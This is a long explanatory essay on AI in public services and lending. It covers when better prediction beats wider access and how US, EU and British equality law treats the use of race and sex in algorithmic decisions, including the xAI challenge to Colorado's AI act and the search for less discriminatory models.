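This lesson may not apply everywhere. Perdomo and colleagues studied only one state, and warn against applying their findings to a place like New York City. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which choosing individuals works better than choosing whole groups only if inequality between the groups is low and the budget is large. For example, the state can help whole schools if nearly all the dropouts attend a few of them, but has to find students one by one if every school has a few dropouts. A 2025 study of help for tenants at risk of eviction found that choosing individuals worked much better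 than choosing neighbourhoods.

### Better predictions or more visits?

Even when an agency needs individual predictions, it may do more good by helping more people than by predicting more accurately. Suppose a service can visit 500 households a year. It uses a model to choose them, and 30% turn out to need help. The service could buy a better model or pay for 250 more visits. Only 24% of the extra households would need help, because the service first visits the households most likely to need it.

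| | Visits | Share in need | Households in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current service | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Better model | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| More visits | 750 | 28% | 210 |

Extra visits reach ten more households in need than the better model does, but the choice depends on cost. At $40 a visit, the extra visits would cost $10,000, or about $167 per additional household. If the better model cost $9,000 a year, it would cost $180 per additional household, so the service should pay for visits. If the model cost $5,000 a year, it would cost $100 per additional household, so the service should buy the model.

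Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, began the formal study of this choice. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, then applied it to programmes that look for the people in greatest need. They divide the gain from expanding a service by the gain from improving its predictions, and call the result the prediction-access ratio:

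ratio = (extra people in need reached by expanding) / (extra people in need reached by predicting better)

In the example, the ratio is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2. The service should expand if expanding costs less than 1.2 times as much as the better model.

In one mathematical model, expanding a programme to cover one percentage point more of the population usually reaches more people than raising R², the share of the variation in people's outcomes that the predictions explain, by one percentage point. Better prediction reaches more people mainly when an agency is choosing almost at random, so that even a crude model helps a lot, or when its predictions are already nearly perfect and it can gain from removing the last mistakes. Most real programmes are somewhere in between.

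Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used the records of 274,515 German jobseekers to test how well a model could predict the length of unemployment. The model explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of spells of unemployment lasted more than a year. To reach three-quarters of the jobseekers at greatest risk, an employment office would have to see about 40% of all jobseekers. A much simpler model, which fits on one sheet of paper, found only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk, and the office might make up the difference by hiring a few more caseworkers.

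One percentage point of R² and one percentage point of capacity can have very different prices, so a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself show which is the better investment. The number of visits also matters, because the service in the example pays for its model once, however many households it visits. If it made 5,000 visits and the new model still raised the share of visited households in need from 30% to 40%, it would reach 500 more households in need for the same $5,000 or $9,000. A national agency therefore has more reason to invest in prediction than a small charity does.

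The answer also depends on whom the agency most wants to help. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, simulated a programme in Ethiopia that gives poor households $100 a year. Surveying a household to estimate how poor it is costs $13. In their starting scenario, the programme had surveyed 20% of households and could pay 5%. If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, that balance is about right, and any extra money should go to both surveys and transfers.

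The researchers then gave more weight to the poorest households, using a standard formula in which an extra dollar is worth eight times as much to a household that has half as much to live on. With this weighting, the programme should move money from transfers to surveys, because an agency that cares most about the worst-off has to know who they are, which is unnecessary when everyone below the poverty line counts equally.

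Aid programmes often lack surveys. During the pandemic, Togo used mobile phone records to choose people for emergency cash. In 2022, Emily Aiken and colleagues estimated that this method wrongly left out 4% to 21% fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government was considering. It would have left out 9% to 35% more than a complete register of households, but Togo didn't have one. Phone data was therefore a good choice in an emergency, but it doesn't justify going without a register permanently.

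All these calculations hold only if reaching people helps them. If a visit does nothing for the household, neither a better model nor 250 more visits is worth buying. Wisconsin's experience suggests a third option, spending the money on improving the help itself.

### What the successes had in common

In the clearest successes, somebody made sure that people used the tool. Swiss placement officers followed 97% of the recommendations they saw. In Sierra Leone, teachers planned lessons around Gemini, and 69% of pupils in those classes used it for at least the 12 hours requested. Google and Fab AI note that when people can choose whether to use a new tool, often only about 5% do. In Baltimore, patients were already at the clinic where the tool was used. Wisconsin's schools, by contrast, were given a score and had to decide what to do with it.

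Fitting a tool into people's normal work is evidently not enough, since the Kenyan AI adviser appeared automatically while officers typed. The successful tools also replaced something that was working badly. Most of the young patients in Baltimore were missing their eye exams, and refugees in Switzerland were out of work for more than three-quarters of their first three years. In Kenya, by contrast, treatment already succeeded for 98% of patients. A poor baseline leaves more room for improvement, which is a reason to expect more from AI where services are worst. But this pattern comes from a handful of trials in different fields, and the next few could easily contradict it.

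Publication bias may make the tools look better than they are. Suppose the true effect of a tutoring tool is 0.10 standard deviations, the median for education programmes. Only about 13 in 100 trials as precise as the one in Sierra Leone would find a statistically significant benefit, and their estimates would all be at least 0.23. If researchers published only those trials, readers would think the tool was more than twice as effective as it is.

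The main results from Switzerland and Sierra Leone were only just statistically significant, so the true effects could be considerably smaller than the estimates. Both teams registered their plans, which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result or choose a flattering measure afterwards. World Bank staff reran the Nigerian calculations and confirmed them, according to the *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* (2025). This rules out calculation errors, but not a lucky sample. The researchers in Kenya published their disappointing result in full, although several worked for the company that runs the clinics.

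The greater risk may come from tools that nobody tests in public. A company can try its product in ten schools and, if the results are poor, drop its plans for a trial without leaving a public record. Google is running similar trials of Guided Learning in several countries and plans to publish reports as it goes. Readers will be able to check whether any of its registered trials are missing from those reports.

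## When may a policy take race or sex into account?

The researchers in Nigeria had to record each pupil's sex to find that tutoring helped girls more than boys. Harm mitigation and equity promotion both need such records. An auditor can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing which applicants are women, and a ministry can't tell whether its chatbot reached the right patients without knowing who used it. But discrimination law limits how institutions may use these records, and in the United States those limits changed a great deal in 2026.

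### Measuring, choosing and deciding

Suppose a bank's credit model approves 60% of men and 45% of women. Calculating those rates already uses data on applicants' sex, but it doesn't change any lending decision.

The bank might then look for another model. Its statisticians find that the current one gives people lower scores for career breaks, which don't predict default. A model that uses rent payments instead is just as accurate and approves 58% of men and 54% of women. If the bank switches because of those approval rates, it has taken sex into account in designing its process. But the new model doesn't use an applicant's sex, and it gives a man and a woman with the same records the same score.

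Or the bank could keep the old model and lower the pass mark for women from 600 to 580. A woman who scores 590 would then pass, while a man with the same score would fail only because of his sex.

US law generally lets the bank measure the gap but forbids the lower pass mark. The argument over AI is mostly about the choice of model. Some lawyers see that choice as ordinary good design, while others see it as a hidden version of the lower pass mark.

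Even measuring can be difficult. US mortgage lenders have to ask applicants their race and sex, but federal rules forbid lenders to ask for most other consumer loans. Banks and regulators therefore often estimate race from a borrower's surname and address. Suppose, to keep to two groups, that 40% of people with a borrower's surname are Black and 60% are white. She lives in a district that is home to 1 in 1,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in 4,000 of its white people. The probability that she is Black is

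(0.4 × 1/1,000) / (0.4 × 1/1,000 + 0.6 × 1/4,000) = 0.73

The bank shouldn't rely on this probability for a single borrower, but it can add up thousands of them to compare approval rates. The method is least accurate for people whose address suggests the wrong race, such as Black borrowers in mostly white suburbs.

### Two readings of equality law

On one reading, equality law forbids the government to classify people by race, whoever benefits. On another, which the legal scholar Owen Fiss developed in 1976, the law exists to end subordination, meaning practices that keep a group in an inferior position. A city that reserved apprenticeships for Black teenagers would break the ban on classification but might help to end subordination. A hiring test that applies to everyone does not classify by race, but it might sustain subordination if it rejects most Black applicants and does not predict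 job performance.

The ban on classification treats excluding a group and making up for that exclusion as the same wrong. The subordination reading avoids this, but somebody has to decide which groups count as subordinated, and for how long. Harvard's admissions were a hard case for it. Students for Fair Admissions argued that the university's preferences for Black and Hispanic applicants came at the expense of Asian Americans, who have also suffered discrimination.

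US courts have moved towards the ban on classification. A government that classifies people by race must show a compelling purpose and no less restrictive way to achieve it. The test for sex is slightly easier to pass. From 2003, universities could pass the test for race by citing the educational benefits of a diverse student body. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that aims such as training future leaders were too vague for a court to measure, that the racial preferences had no end date, and that favouring some applicants disadvantages others when places are limited. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that ignoring race will not make a racially unequal society equal.

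The ruling barred universities from favouring individual applicants by race for the sake of diversity. They may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, and governments still have some room to remedy specific, illegal discrimination. The ruling didn't decide whether an institution may measure its results by race, or adopt a race-neutral rule partly because of whom it will help. It applied only to public bodies and to organisations that take federal money, which include most hospitals. Other statutes cover private employers and lenders, though people who sue them now often cite the ruling.

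### Is choosing a fairer model discrimination?

The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that many ways of removing bias from a model are not preferential treatment, and so don't need the special justification that affirmative action does. For example, when the bank stops penalising career breaks, it removes an unjustified obstacle, and women gain only what they would have had without it.

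The most awkward precedent for this view is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, saw that no Black candidates would be promoted immediately, and threw out the results. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against the candidates who had done well, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Kim reads the case narrowly, arguing that New Haven took something away from identifiable people who had studied for the exam, whereas a bank that revises its model before scoring anyone does not. The Court also accepted that an employer designing a test may consider how to make it fair to people of every race.

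Kim's argument is persuasive for the bank with two equally accurate models. It is less persuasive for a bank that tries one model after another until its approval rates match a target, or gives up accuracy to reach that target, because the effect on each group is then the main reason for the choice. The argument doesn't help an employer that wants to add points to one group's scores, because a federal statute has since 1991 forbidden employers to adjust test scores, or use different pass marks, by race or sex.

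Some technical fairness methods take race or sex into account. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warned that courts might reject such methods under the university admissions cases, and looked for a safer basis in the law on government contracts. Under that law, a city may favour minority-owned firms if it has strong evidence that it took part in discriminating against them and the preference is no larger than the evidence supports.

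For example, suppose a city trains a model on its caseworkers' past ratings of families who asked for help. A careful review finds that the caseworkers rated Black families' needs 4 points too low on a 100-point scale. By Ho and Xiang's reasoning, the city would have grounds to add 4 points to these families' scores, but could not add 10 to equalise the results. It would have to stop the adjustment once new ratings no longer contained the error.

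This gives the remedy a size and an end date, which the Harvard policy lacked, so the argument should hold up better under the 2023 ruling than arguments from diversity. But few institutions have such evidence, and they have a reason not to look for it, because documenting their own discrimination helps people who want to sue them. A software company couldn't use the argument to address a racial gap that originated elsewhere in society.

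### The xAI case

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the state's 2024 AI act, which would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the act would force the company to change what its chatbot Grok tells people, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague to obey, and denied people equal protection of the laws.

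The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, and the court allowed it. The department had never intervened against a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department made only the equal protection argument, which had two parts.

The department argued, in part, that the act compelled discrimination. Companies would have had to prevent even unintentional gaps between groups, and it argued that they could do so only by adjusting their models with race and sex in mind. If a university has 100 places and adjusts its model to admit more women, it must turn away some men it would otherwise have admitted. The complaint describes this as preferring demographic characteristics to "accurate and merit-based outputs" (quoted in The Colorado Sun, 2026).

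The Justice Department (2026) also argued that the act authorised discrimination. The act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded AI used for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which the department called an explicit exception for discriminatory algorithms.

Colorado has good answers to the first part. The act covered only "unlawful" effects, and disparate-impact law has never made a gap unlawful in itself, because an employer can defend a practice that its business needs. The bank in the example could have taken reasonable care by removing career breaks from its model, and no man has a right to have them penalised. The department's theory would also threaten much older laws. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it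 in housing in 2015. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that the Court would one day have to decide whether such laws are compatible with equal protection, but no majority has ruled them incompatible.

The department has a point about incentives. In the 2015 case, the Court warned that liability without proper limits could push organisations into using quotas. A company that can't tell what counts as reasonable care may decide that equal numbers from each group are the easiest way to avoid liability. That is a reason to define the duty precisely and to let companies justify a gap between groups. The 2024 act left much of this to existing law.

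The second part depends on what "expanding a pool" means. If an employer uses AI to advertise a job in more places and then assesses everyone the same way, it rejects nobody because of race. But a "participant pool" could also mean the people a programme selects, in which case the exemption would have covered selecting them by race. An exemption from one state act doesn't excuse anyone from federal law, so a company that did this could still have faced a lawsuit. The department can cite a 1967 precedent, though, in which the Supreme Court struck down a change to California's constitution because it encouraged private owners to discriminate in selling homes.

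No judge has ruled on any of this. xAI, the department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026), and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April (US District Court for the District of Colorado, *Minute Order*, 2026). The order forbids Weiser to enforce the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same legislative session, until the court has ruled on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. It also protects companies from penalties for anything they do up to 14 days after that ruling. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026) describe Weiser's promise as covering only xAI, but the order contains no such limit. They also note that Weiser, who has to defend the act, had expressed reservations about it.

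xAI must file its request within 28 days of the final rules. Weiser adopted those on 19 November, so the deadline is 17 December. The replacement act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but if the court ruled on 1 March, for example, Weiser could act only on violations after 15 March.

The replacement also dropped the duty of care that the department called compelled discrimination, leaving the department little to challenge on that ground. xAI may amend its complaint to argue instead that notices and explanations are compelled speech. The court may therefore never decide whether a state can require companies to prevent disparate impact. The political dispute continues. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a federal proposal still singled out Colorado's repealed act. The department could also make the same argument against Illinois,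 which holds employers liable for AI with discriminatory effects.

### Lending rules in 2026

In lending, the federal government has changed the rules without waiting for a court or Congress. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in credit, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) interprets it through rules called Regulation B. In April 2026, the CFPB revised those rules in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July.

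The revised rules state that the act does not cover disparate impact. So if the bank's model penalises career breaks but the bank doesn't mean to disadvantage women, the CFPB will not treat the result as discrimination. The agency's main argument is that the employment and housing statutes refer to the effects of a practice, whereas the credit act bans discrimination "on the basis of" a trait. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact since 1977, but the CFPB says this was based only on congressional committee reports. Like the Justice Department, the agency also fears that lenders will consider race and sex when they write their policies, to avoid liability for disparate impact.

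Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal came from opponents, including state attorneys general. Many of them argued that the text does support disparate-impact claims, and that such claims matter more as AI makes lending decisions more complex. Even some supporters were unsure what they could still do, and a few commenters asked whether lenders may lawfully use methods such as estimating race to check their own compliance. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree with the CFPB. Since 2024, courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so the old interpretation would not bind them either.

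Another change narrows the rule against discouraging people from applying. The rule now covers only statements of intent to discriminate, and encouraging one group does not count as discouraging the others. This could protect a bank that advertises only in rich white suburbs, but also one that advertises in Spanish to reach people who have never had a loan. The change therefore removes a safeguard against harm but leaves more room for outreach.

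The last change affects special purpose credit programmes, which are a form of equity promotion. In 1976 Congress allowed for-profit lenders to offer credit "to meet special social needs", and provided that turning other people away from such a programme would not count as discrimination. For example, a bank could offer cheaper mortgages to Black first-time buyers if it had a written plan and if those buyers would otherwise probably get worse terms or no loan. The revised rules bar for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that this practically eliminates such programmes at for-profit lenders. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

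The CFPB has a stronger legal case here than on disparate impact, because the statute requires it to set the standards for these programmes. But a 1976 congressional report described the exemption as meant for people who would otherwise "effectively be denied credit". The new ban applies even to a lender that can prove this about the group it wants to help, which is hard to reconcile with that purpose.

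The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many lenders that aren't banks, also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that the CFPB had withdrawn its older advice on special purpose programmes in June. On 25 August seven agencies withdrew joint guidance from 2022 that had encouraged lenders to offer such programmes, according to Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026). Place's *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* (2026) reports that some banks had already closed their programmes because they expected the change.

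On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn all three changes to Regulation B. This was the second suit against the revision, after one in Washington, D.C. One of their arguments is that lenders still refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

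Even if the plaintiffs win, borrowers may not be able to recover for harm done before the ruling, because the credit act protects lenders who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, including one that a court later strikes down.

### What US law still allows

A law still applies after a regulator stops enforcing it. People who think a mortgage lender's model has an unjustified effect on Black applicants can still sue under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands. Rejected job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the 1991 statute, and borrowers can ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit act. But like the woman with a score of 41, all of them need figures on other applicants that only the company has. A federal investigator can demand those figures before anyone sues, so the loss of enforcement matters even where the law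 hasn't changed.

States can provide some of this protection. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over AI underwriting that allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One factor in the underwriting was the average default rate at an applicant's college. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules that cover automated hiring tools. Borrowers and job applicants in states without such rules have less protection.

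States can also be stricter about preferences. California's constitution has banned racial and sex preferences in public hiring, education and contracting since 1996.

To promote equity, lenders can still use the credit act's exemptions for non-profit lenders and for programmes authorised by statute to help economically disadvantaged people. A for-profit bank can offer special terms to people with low incomes or no credit history. Hospitals can still commission tools for speakers of particular languages, and those that take federal money must give patients with limited English meaningful access to care.

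### The European Union

EU law treats all three uses of group data differently.

| Use of group data | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring results by group | Generally legal, though lenders often may not ask for the data | Generally legal for sex, but for ethnicity only under an exception |
| Choosing a model with group effects in mind | Disputed | Generally legal, and sometimes necessary to avoid indirect discrimination |
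| Using race or sex in a decision about one person | Rarely legal for race, slightly easier for a government to justify for sex | Sometimes legal between equally qualified candidates |

Indirect discrimination is the EU's counterpart to disparate impact. Member states must also let victims challenge it, and the Commission has shown no sign of following the CFPB.

In EU law, "positive action" means measures that favour a disadvantaged group. Member states may use it but don't have to. The European Court of Justice has set limits in cases about sex. In 1995 it rejected a rule from Bremen that automatically promoted a woman over an equally qualified man. Two years later it accepted a similar rule from North Rhine-Westphalia, because a man could still be chosen for reasons specific to him. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. An employer's software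 could therefore flag when a man and a woman are equally qualified and suggest the woman where women are under-represented, provided that national law allows it and a person considers the man's case.

In 2022 the EU set a target for the boards of large listed companies. By June 2026, the under-represented sex should hold 40% of non-executive seats or a third of all directors' seats. Companies that fall short must normally choose a candidate of that sex over an equally qualified candidate of the other sex.

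A directive from 2000 also allows positive action by ethnicity, but such action is hard to design without data on ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing that data unless an exception applies, and France restricts ethnic statistics especially tightly. The AI Act makes an exception for correcting bias in high-risk systems, but the developer must show that other data, such as synthetic data, wouldn't work. It must also limit who can see the records, keep them from other organisations, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them.

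So European governments have more legal freedom than American ones to help a minority, but they often can't count its members. American governments usually have the count but may not be allowed to act on it. The AI Act's exception also favours harm mitigation, because it doesn't cover finding out which minorities have no chatbot.

### Targeting by need or place

A government that can't select people by race can select them by income, neighbourhood or language. How well this works depends on how closely disadvantage is correlated with these characteristics. Suppose a city has 100,000 households, of which 20,000 belong to a disadvantaged minority. In the city, 8,000 minority households and 12,000 others are poor. Four of its neighbourhoods have 10,000 households in total. They contain 6,000 minority households, of which 3,000 are poor, and 4,000 others, of which 1,000 are poor. The city has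 5,000 places on an AI tutoring programme and gives them out by lottery.

| Who gets a place | Places for poor households | Places for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Any household | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Poor households | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Any household in the four neighbourhoods | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Poor households, starting with the four neighbourhoods | 5,000 | About 3,300 |

Selecting households by need gives the minority a share of the places twice as large as its share of the population, without anyone asking about race. Selecting by neighbourhood gives it an even larger share but wastes most of the places on households that aren't poor. The city does best by combining the two, although about 4,700 of the minority's poor households, all outside the four neighbourhoods, still get nothing.

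The combination is also the easiest to defend in court, as long as the city chose the neighbourhoods for their poverty. Choosing them for their racial make-up would raise the same dispute as choosing a model. So far courts have mostly allowed neutral rules of this kind. In 2020 Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, dropped its entrance exam and reserved places for the best pupils from each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year, though two justices objected and a future court could side with them.

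Neutral targeting can be expensive and incomplete. The University of California told the Supreme Court in 2022 that it had spent over half a billion dollars on race-neutral ways to recruit a diverse student body since the state banned racial preferences, and had still fallen short. The university had an interest in saying this, because it was arguing for preferences elsewhere. But the economist Zachary Bleemer independently found that after the ban, applicants from under-represented minorities earned about 5% less a year from age 24 to 34, with most of the loss among Hispanic applicants.

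Income is a particularly poor guide to wealth. In a 2022 Federal Reserve survey, the typical white family had about $285,000 in assets after debts and the typical Black family about $45,000, a much wider gap than the one in income. A bank that wants to help people whose families can't contribute to a deposit would reach more of them by asking about their savings, or whether their parents ever owned a home, than about their salary.

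Selecting people by where they live cannot address differences between men and women, who live in the same neighbourhoods and often in the same households. A programme can sometimes select by circumstances instead. For example, a training scheme for people returning to work after caring for a relative would reach mostly women but also admit men who had done the same.

Targeting help by need or place doesn't fix a product that works badly for a group at every income. A wealthy Black patient can get the same false reading from a pulse oximeter as a poor one, and a subsidy for poor districts doesn't help her. Neutral targeting can therefore replace much of the use of race in deciding who gets help, but finding out who gets a worse product still requires measuring how well it works for each group.

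## Can one rule both prevent harm and promote equity?

Measuring how well a product works for each group doesn't improve the product, but a rule can also require whoever finds a gap to look for a better alternative. Lawyers and governments have designed such rules for companies in the United States, public bodies in Britain, and organisations in Canada whose AI affects disabled people.

### The search for a less discriminatory model

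Many different models can usually predict loan repayment equally well, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects the common assumptions that one model predicts best and that a bank must give up accuracy to get a fairer one.

Equally accurate models can make different mistakes. Suppose two lending models each wrongly reject 100 applicants who would have repaid. If 70 of those applicants are Black under one model and 40 under the other, the bank loses the same amount of business, but the second model wrongly rejects 30 fewer Black applicants. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory alternative almost always exists. The improvement it offers could still be too small to matter.

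Developers seldom find such models by accident, because each choice they make rules out other possible models, and they tend to focus on accuracy. A deliberate search might have four steps:

1. The developer builds many versions of the model, changing the variables, the training records, the technical settings, and even the outcome it predicts (one missed payment, say, or a complete failure to repay).
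2. The developer tests each version on past applicants whose records it did not learn from, and discards those that are not accurate enough.
3. From the rest, the developer picks the version with the best results for the disadvantaged group.
4. The developer tests that version again on fresh records, because the best of 200 versions probably owes some of its success to luck.

Suppose a bank has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants. It uses Model A, and a search turns up Model B.

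| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 4,800 (60%) | 4,720 (59%) |
| Black applicants approved | 840 (42%) | 960 (48%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Total loans | 5,640 | 5,680 |
| Defaults | 282 (5.0%) | 290 (5.1%) |

Model B approves 120 more Black applicants and 80 fewer white ones, and its ratio just satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the ratio alone would be a bad guide, because a bank can also raise it by levelling down. For example, a Model C that approved 50% of white applicants and 42% of Black ones would have a ratio of 0.84 without helping any Black applicants.

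### Who pays for Model B?

Switching to Model B may not cost the bank anything. With Model B, the bank makes 32 more loans that customers repay and 8 more that they don't. If it earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, switching costs it $32,000, or about 3% of its profit. But if it loses only $1,500 on each default, it gains $4,000.

Some white applicants are harmed because they lose a loan they would have had under Model A. If the two models are equally accurate, these applicants had no better claim to a loan than the Black applicants whom Model A turned away. This argument doesn't undo their loss, and it weakens if Model B is less accurate. The eight extra borrowers who default are also harmed, since they are left with debts and damaged credit records, and some of them may be the people the bank meant to help.

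*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains that under US law, an alternative must serve the company's goals equally well. A strict reading rules out Model B, because its default rate is 5.1% rather than 5.0%. But chance alone typically shifts the default rate on this many loans by about 0.3 percentage points, so the bank can't reliably tell which model predicts better. The bank also never learned whether the people it used to reject would have repaid, so the 5.1% is partly a guess.

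Black and colleagues use the online lender Upstart as a case study. In 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups to let a law firm examine its lending model. The firm found a version that was fairer to Black applicants, but the firm and Upstart could not agree on whether that version was accurate enough. They had not resolved the disagreement when the project ended in 2024.

A legislature could avoid such a stalemate by setting a margin in advance. For example, it could require a bank to adopt any fairer model that costs it less than 1% of its profit. If the margin is zero, the rule only stops the bank from doing needless harm. A larger margin makes the bank or its other customers pay for a better outcome, so the rule starts to promote equity, but it also becomes harder to defend in an American court.

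Sceptics worry that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since the next one might always be fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which a company keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparate impact is large enough. Suppose a bank pays $5,000 for each batch of 50 models. The first batch produces a model that approves 100 more Black applicants, the second produces one that approves another 18, and a third would add 2. If the law values an extra approval at $500, the second batch is worth $9,000 and the third only $1,000, so the bank should stop after two. The bank has to use statistics to predict the third result from the first two, and someone has to set the $500 value, which statistics can't determine.

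### Who has to search?

In the US, someone who sues over disparate impact must now identify a fairer alternative herself once the company has justified its model. The woman with a score of 41 could hardly do that, because she has neither the other applicants' records nor the means to train a model. Black and colleagues would require the company to show that it had searched reasonably for an alternative before it used the model, and would write a duty to search into new AI regulation. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the argument, adds that a company can hardly call a model "necessary" when an equally accurate and fairer one is available.

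No court had considered this duty when Black and colleagues proposed it. Several federal and state regulators had told companies to search, but the federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability altogether. The proposal also covers only employment, housing and credit. It helps only people who apply, so a family that never applies for a loan because the nearest bank branch is 40 miles away gains nothing from Model B.

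### The British equality duty

Section 149 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 gives public bodies a positive duty, a legal obligation to advance equality as well as avoid discrimination. In everything they do, they must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity, and foster good relations between groups. The duty grew out of a 1999 report that found institutional racism in the police while examining the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager.

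A British hospital that plans to buy an English-only chatbot must therefore consider whether the chatbot will give some ethnic groups worse advice. It must also consider whether minority patients who speak little English need something else, though it doesn't have to buy them anything.

The leading case on AI is *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020). South Wales Police had scanned crowds in Cardiff with facial recognition software, which compared each face with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to two of these operations. He argued that the police had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, though he did not allege that it was. The Court of Appeal accepted his argument.

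The police argued that officers checked every match before they approached anyone. The court replied that people also make mistakes in recognising faces, and that the duty concerns what an authority finds out beforehand. The police also argued that the manufacturer kept its training data secret for commercial reasons. The court found this understandable but held that a public body can't hand its duty over to a supplier. The fact that the police were only running a trial didn't excuse them either. The judges thought that gathering information was, if anything, more important before and during a trial.

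A police officer had also reviewed 290 alerts, 208 of them false, and found that 98.5% of the people falsely matched were white. He concluded that he had seen no ethnic bias. But the police had deleted the images of everyone who passed without an alert, to protect their privacy, so nobody knew how many people from each ethnic group the cameras had scanned.

The same false alerts could come from software biased in either direction, depending on the crowd's racial makeup. The alerts involved about 205 white people and 3 others. Suppose 50,000 people walked past. If 500 of them were not white, the software wrongly flagged 0.6% of that group and 0.4% of white people. If 5,000 were not white, it wrongly flagged 0.06% of that group and nearly 0.5% of white people.

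The court declared that the force had broken the law, which was the only remedy either side thought necessary. The ruling did not stop the police from using facial recognition, but it made testing hard to avoid. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested a later version of the software for two police forces. It found no significant difference between ethnic groups at the setting the forces used, but more false matches for Black people at looser settings. The police now have a reason to keep the setting strict.

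### Is considering equality enough?

Critics usually object that the duty is procedural, and the judges in *Bridges* accepted that it governs "process and not outcome". Once an authority has considered equality rigorously, it decides how much weight to give equality. Legal scholars such as Sandra Fredman have objected that an authority can consider equality carefully and then change nothing.

This happened with the Independent Living Fund, which helped severely disabled people live at home. In 2013 the Court of Appeal overturned the government's decision to close the fund because the minister had not given the duty proper attention. The government reconsidered, reached the same decision, and closed the fund in 2015.

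The judges in *Bridges* replied that good procedures tend to produce better decisions and make authorities accountable. The case supports them in one respect. Bridges didn't have to prove that the software had hurt anyone, because the duty makes the public body responsible for finding out.

It works less well for promoting equity. *Bridges* concerned the part of the duty about eliminating discrimination, and the court had a police operation to examine. If a hospital never considers commissioning a chatbot in another language, a patient may have no decision to challenge.

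Official guidance tries to correct this. *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022), from Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), covers the benefits of AI as well as the risks. UKAuthority reported that when the EHRC issued later guidance, its chief executive told public bodies to consider both the positive and the negative effects on people with protected characteristics. Local Government Lawyer's *LGA publishes guide to procuring AI* describes questions that English councils should ask before buying a system, including whether it is likely to benefit staff or residents and advance equality of opportunity, and whether it might discriminate. Ali-Adib's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* (2025) lists six case studies of how councils can meet the duty when they commission AI.

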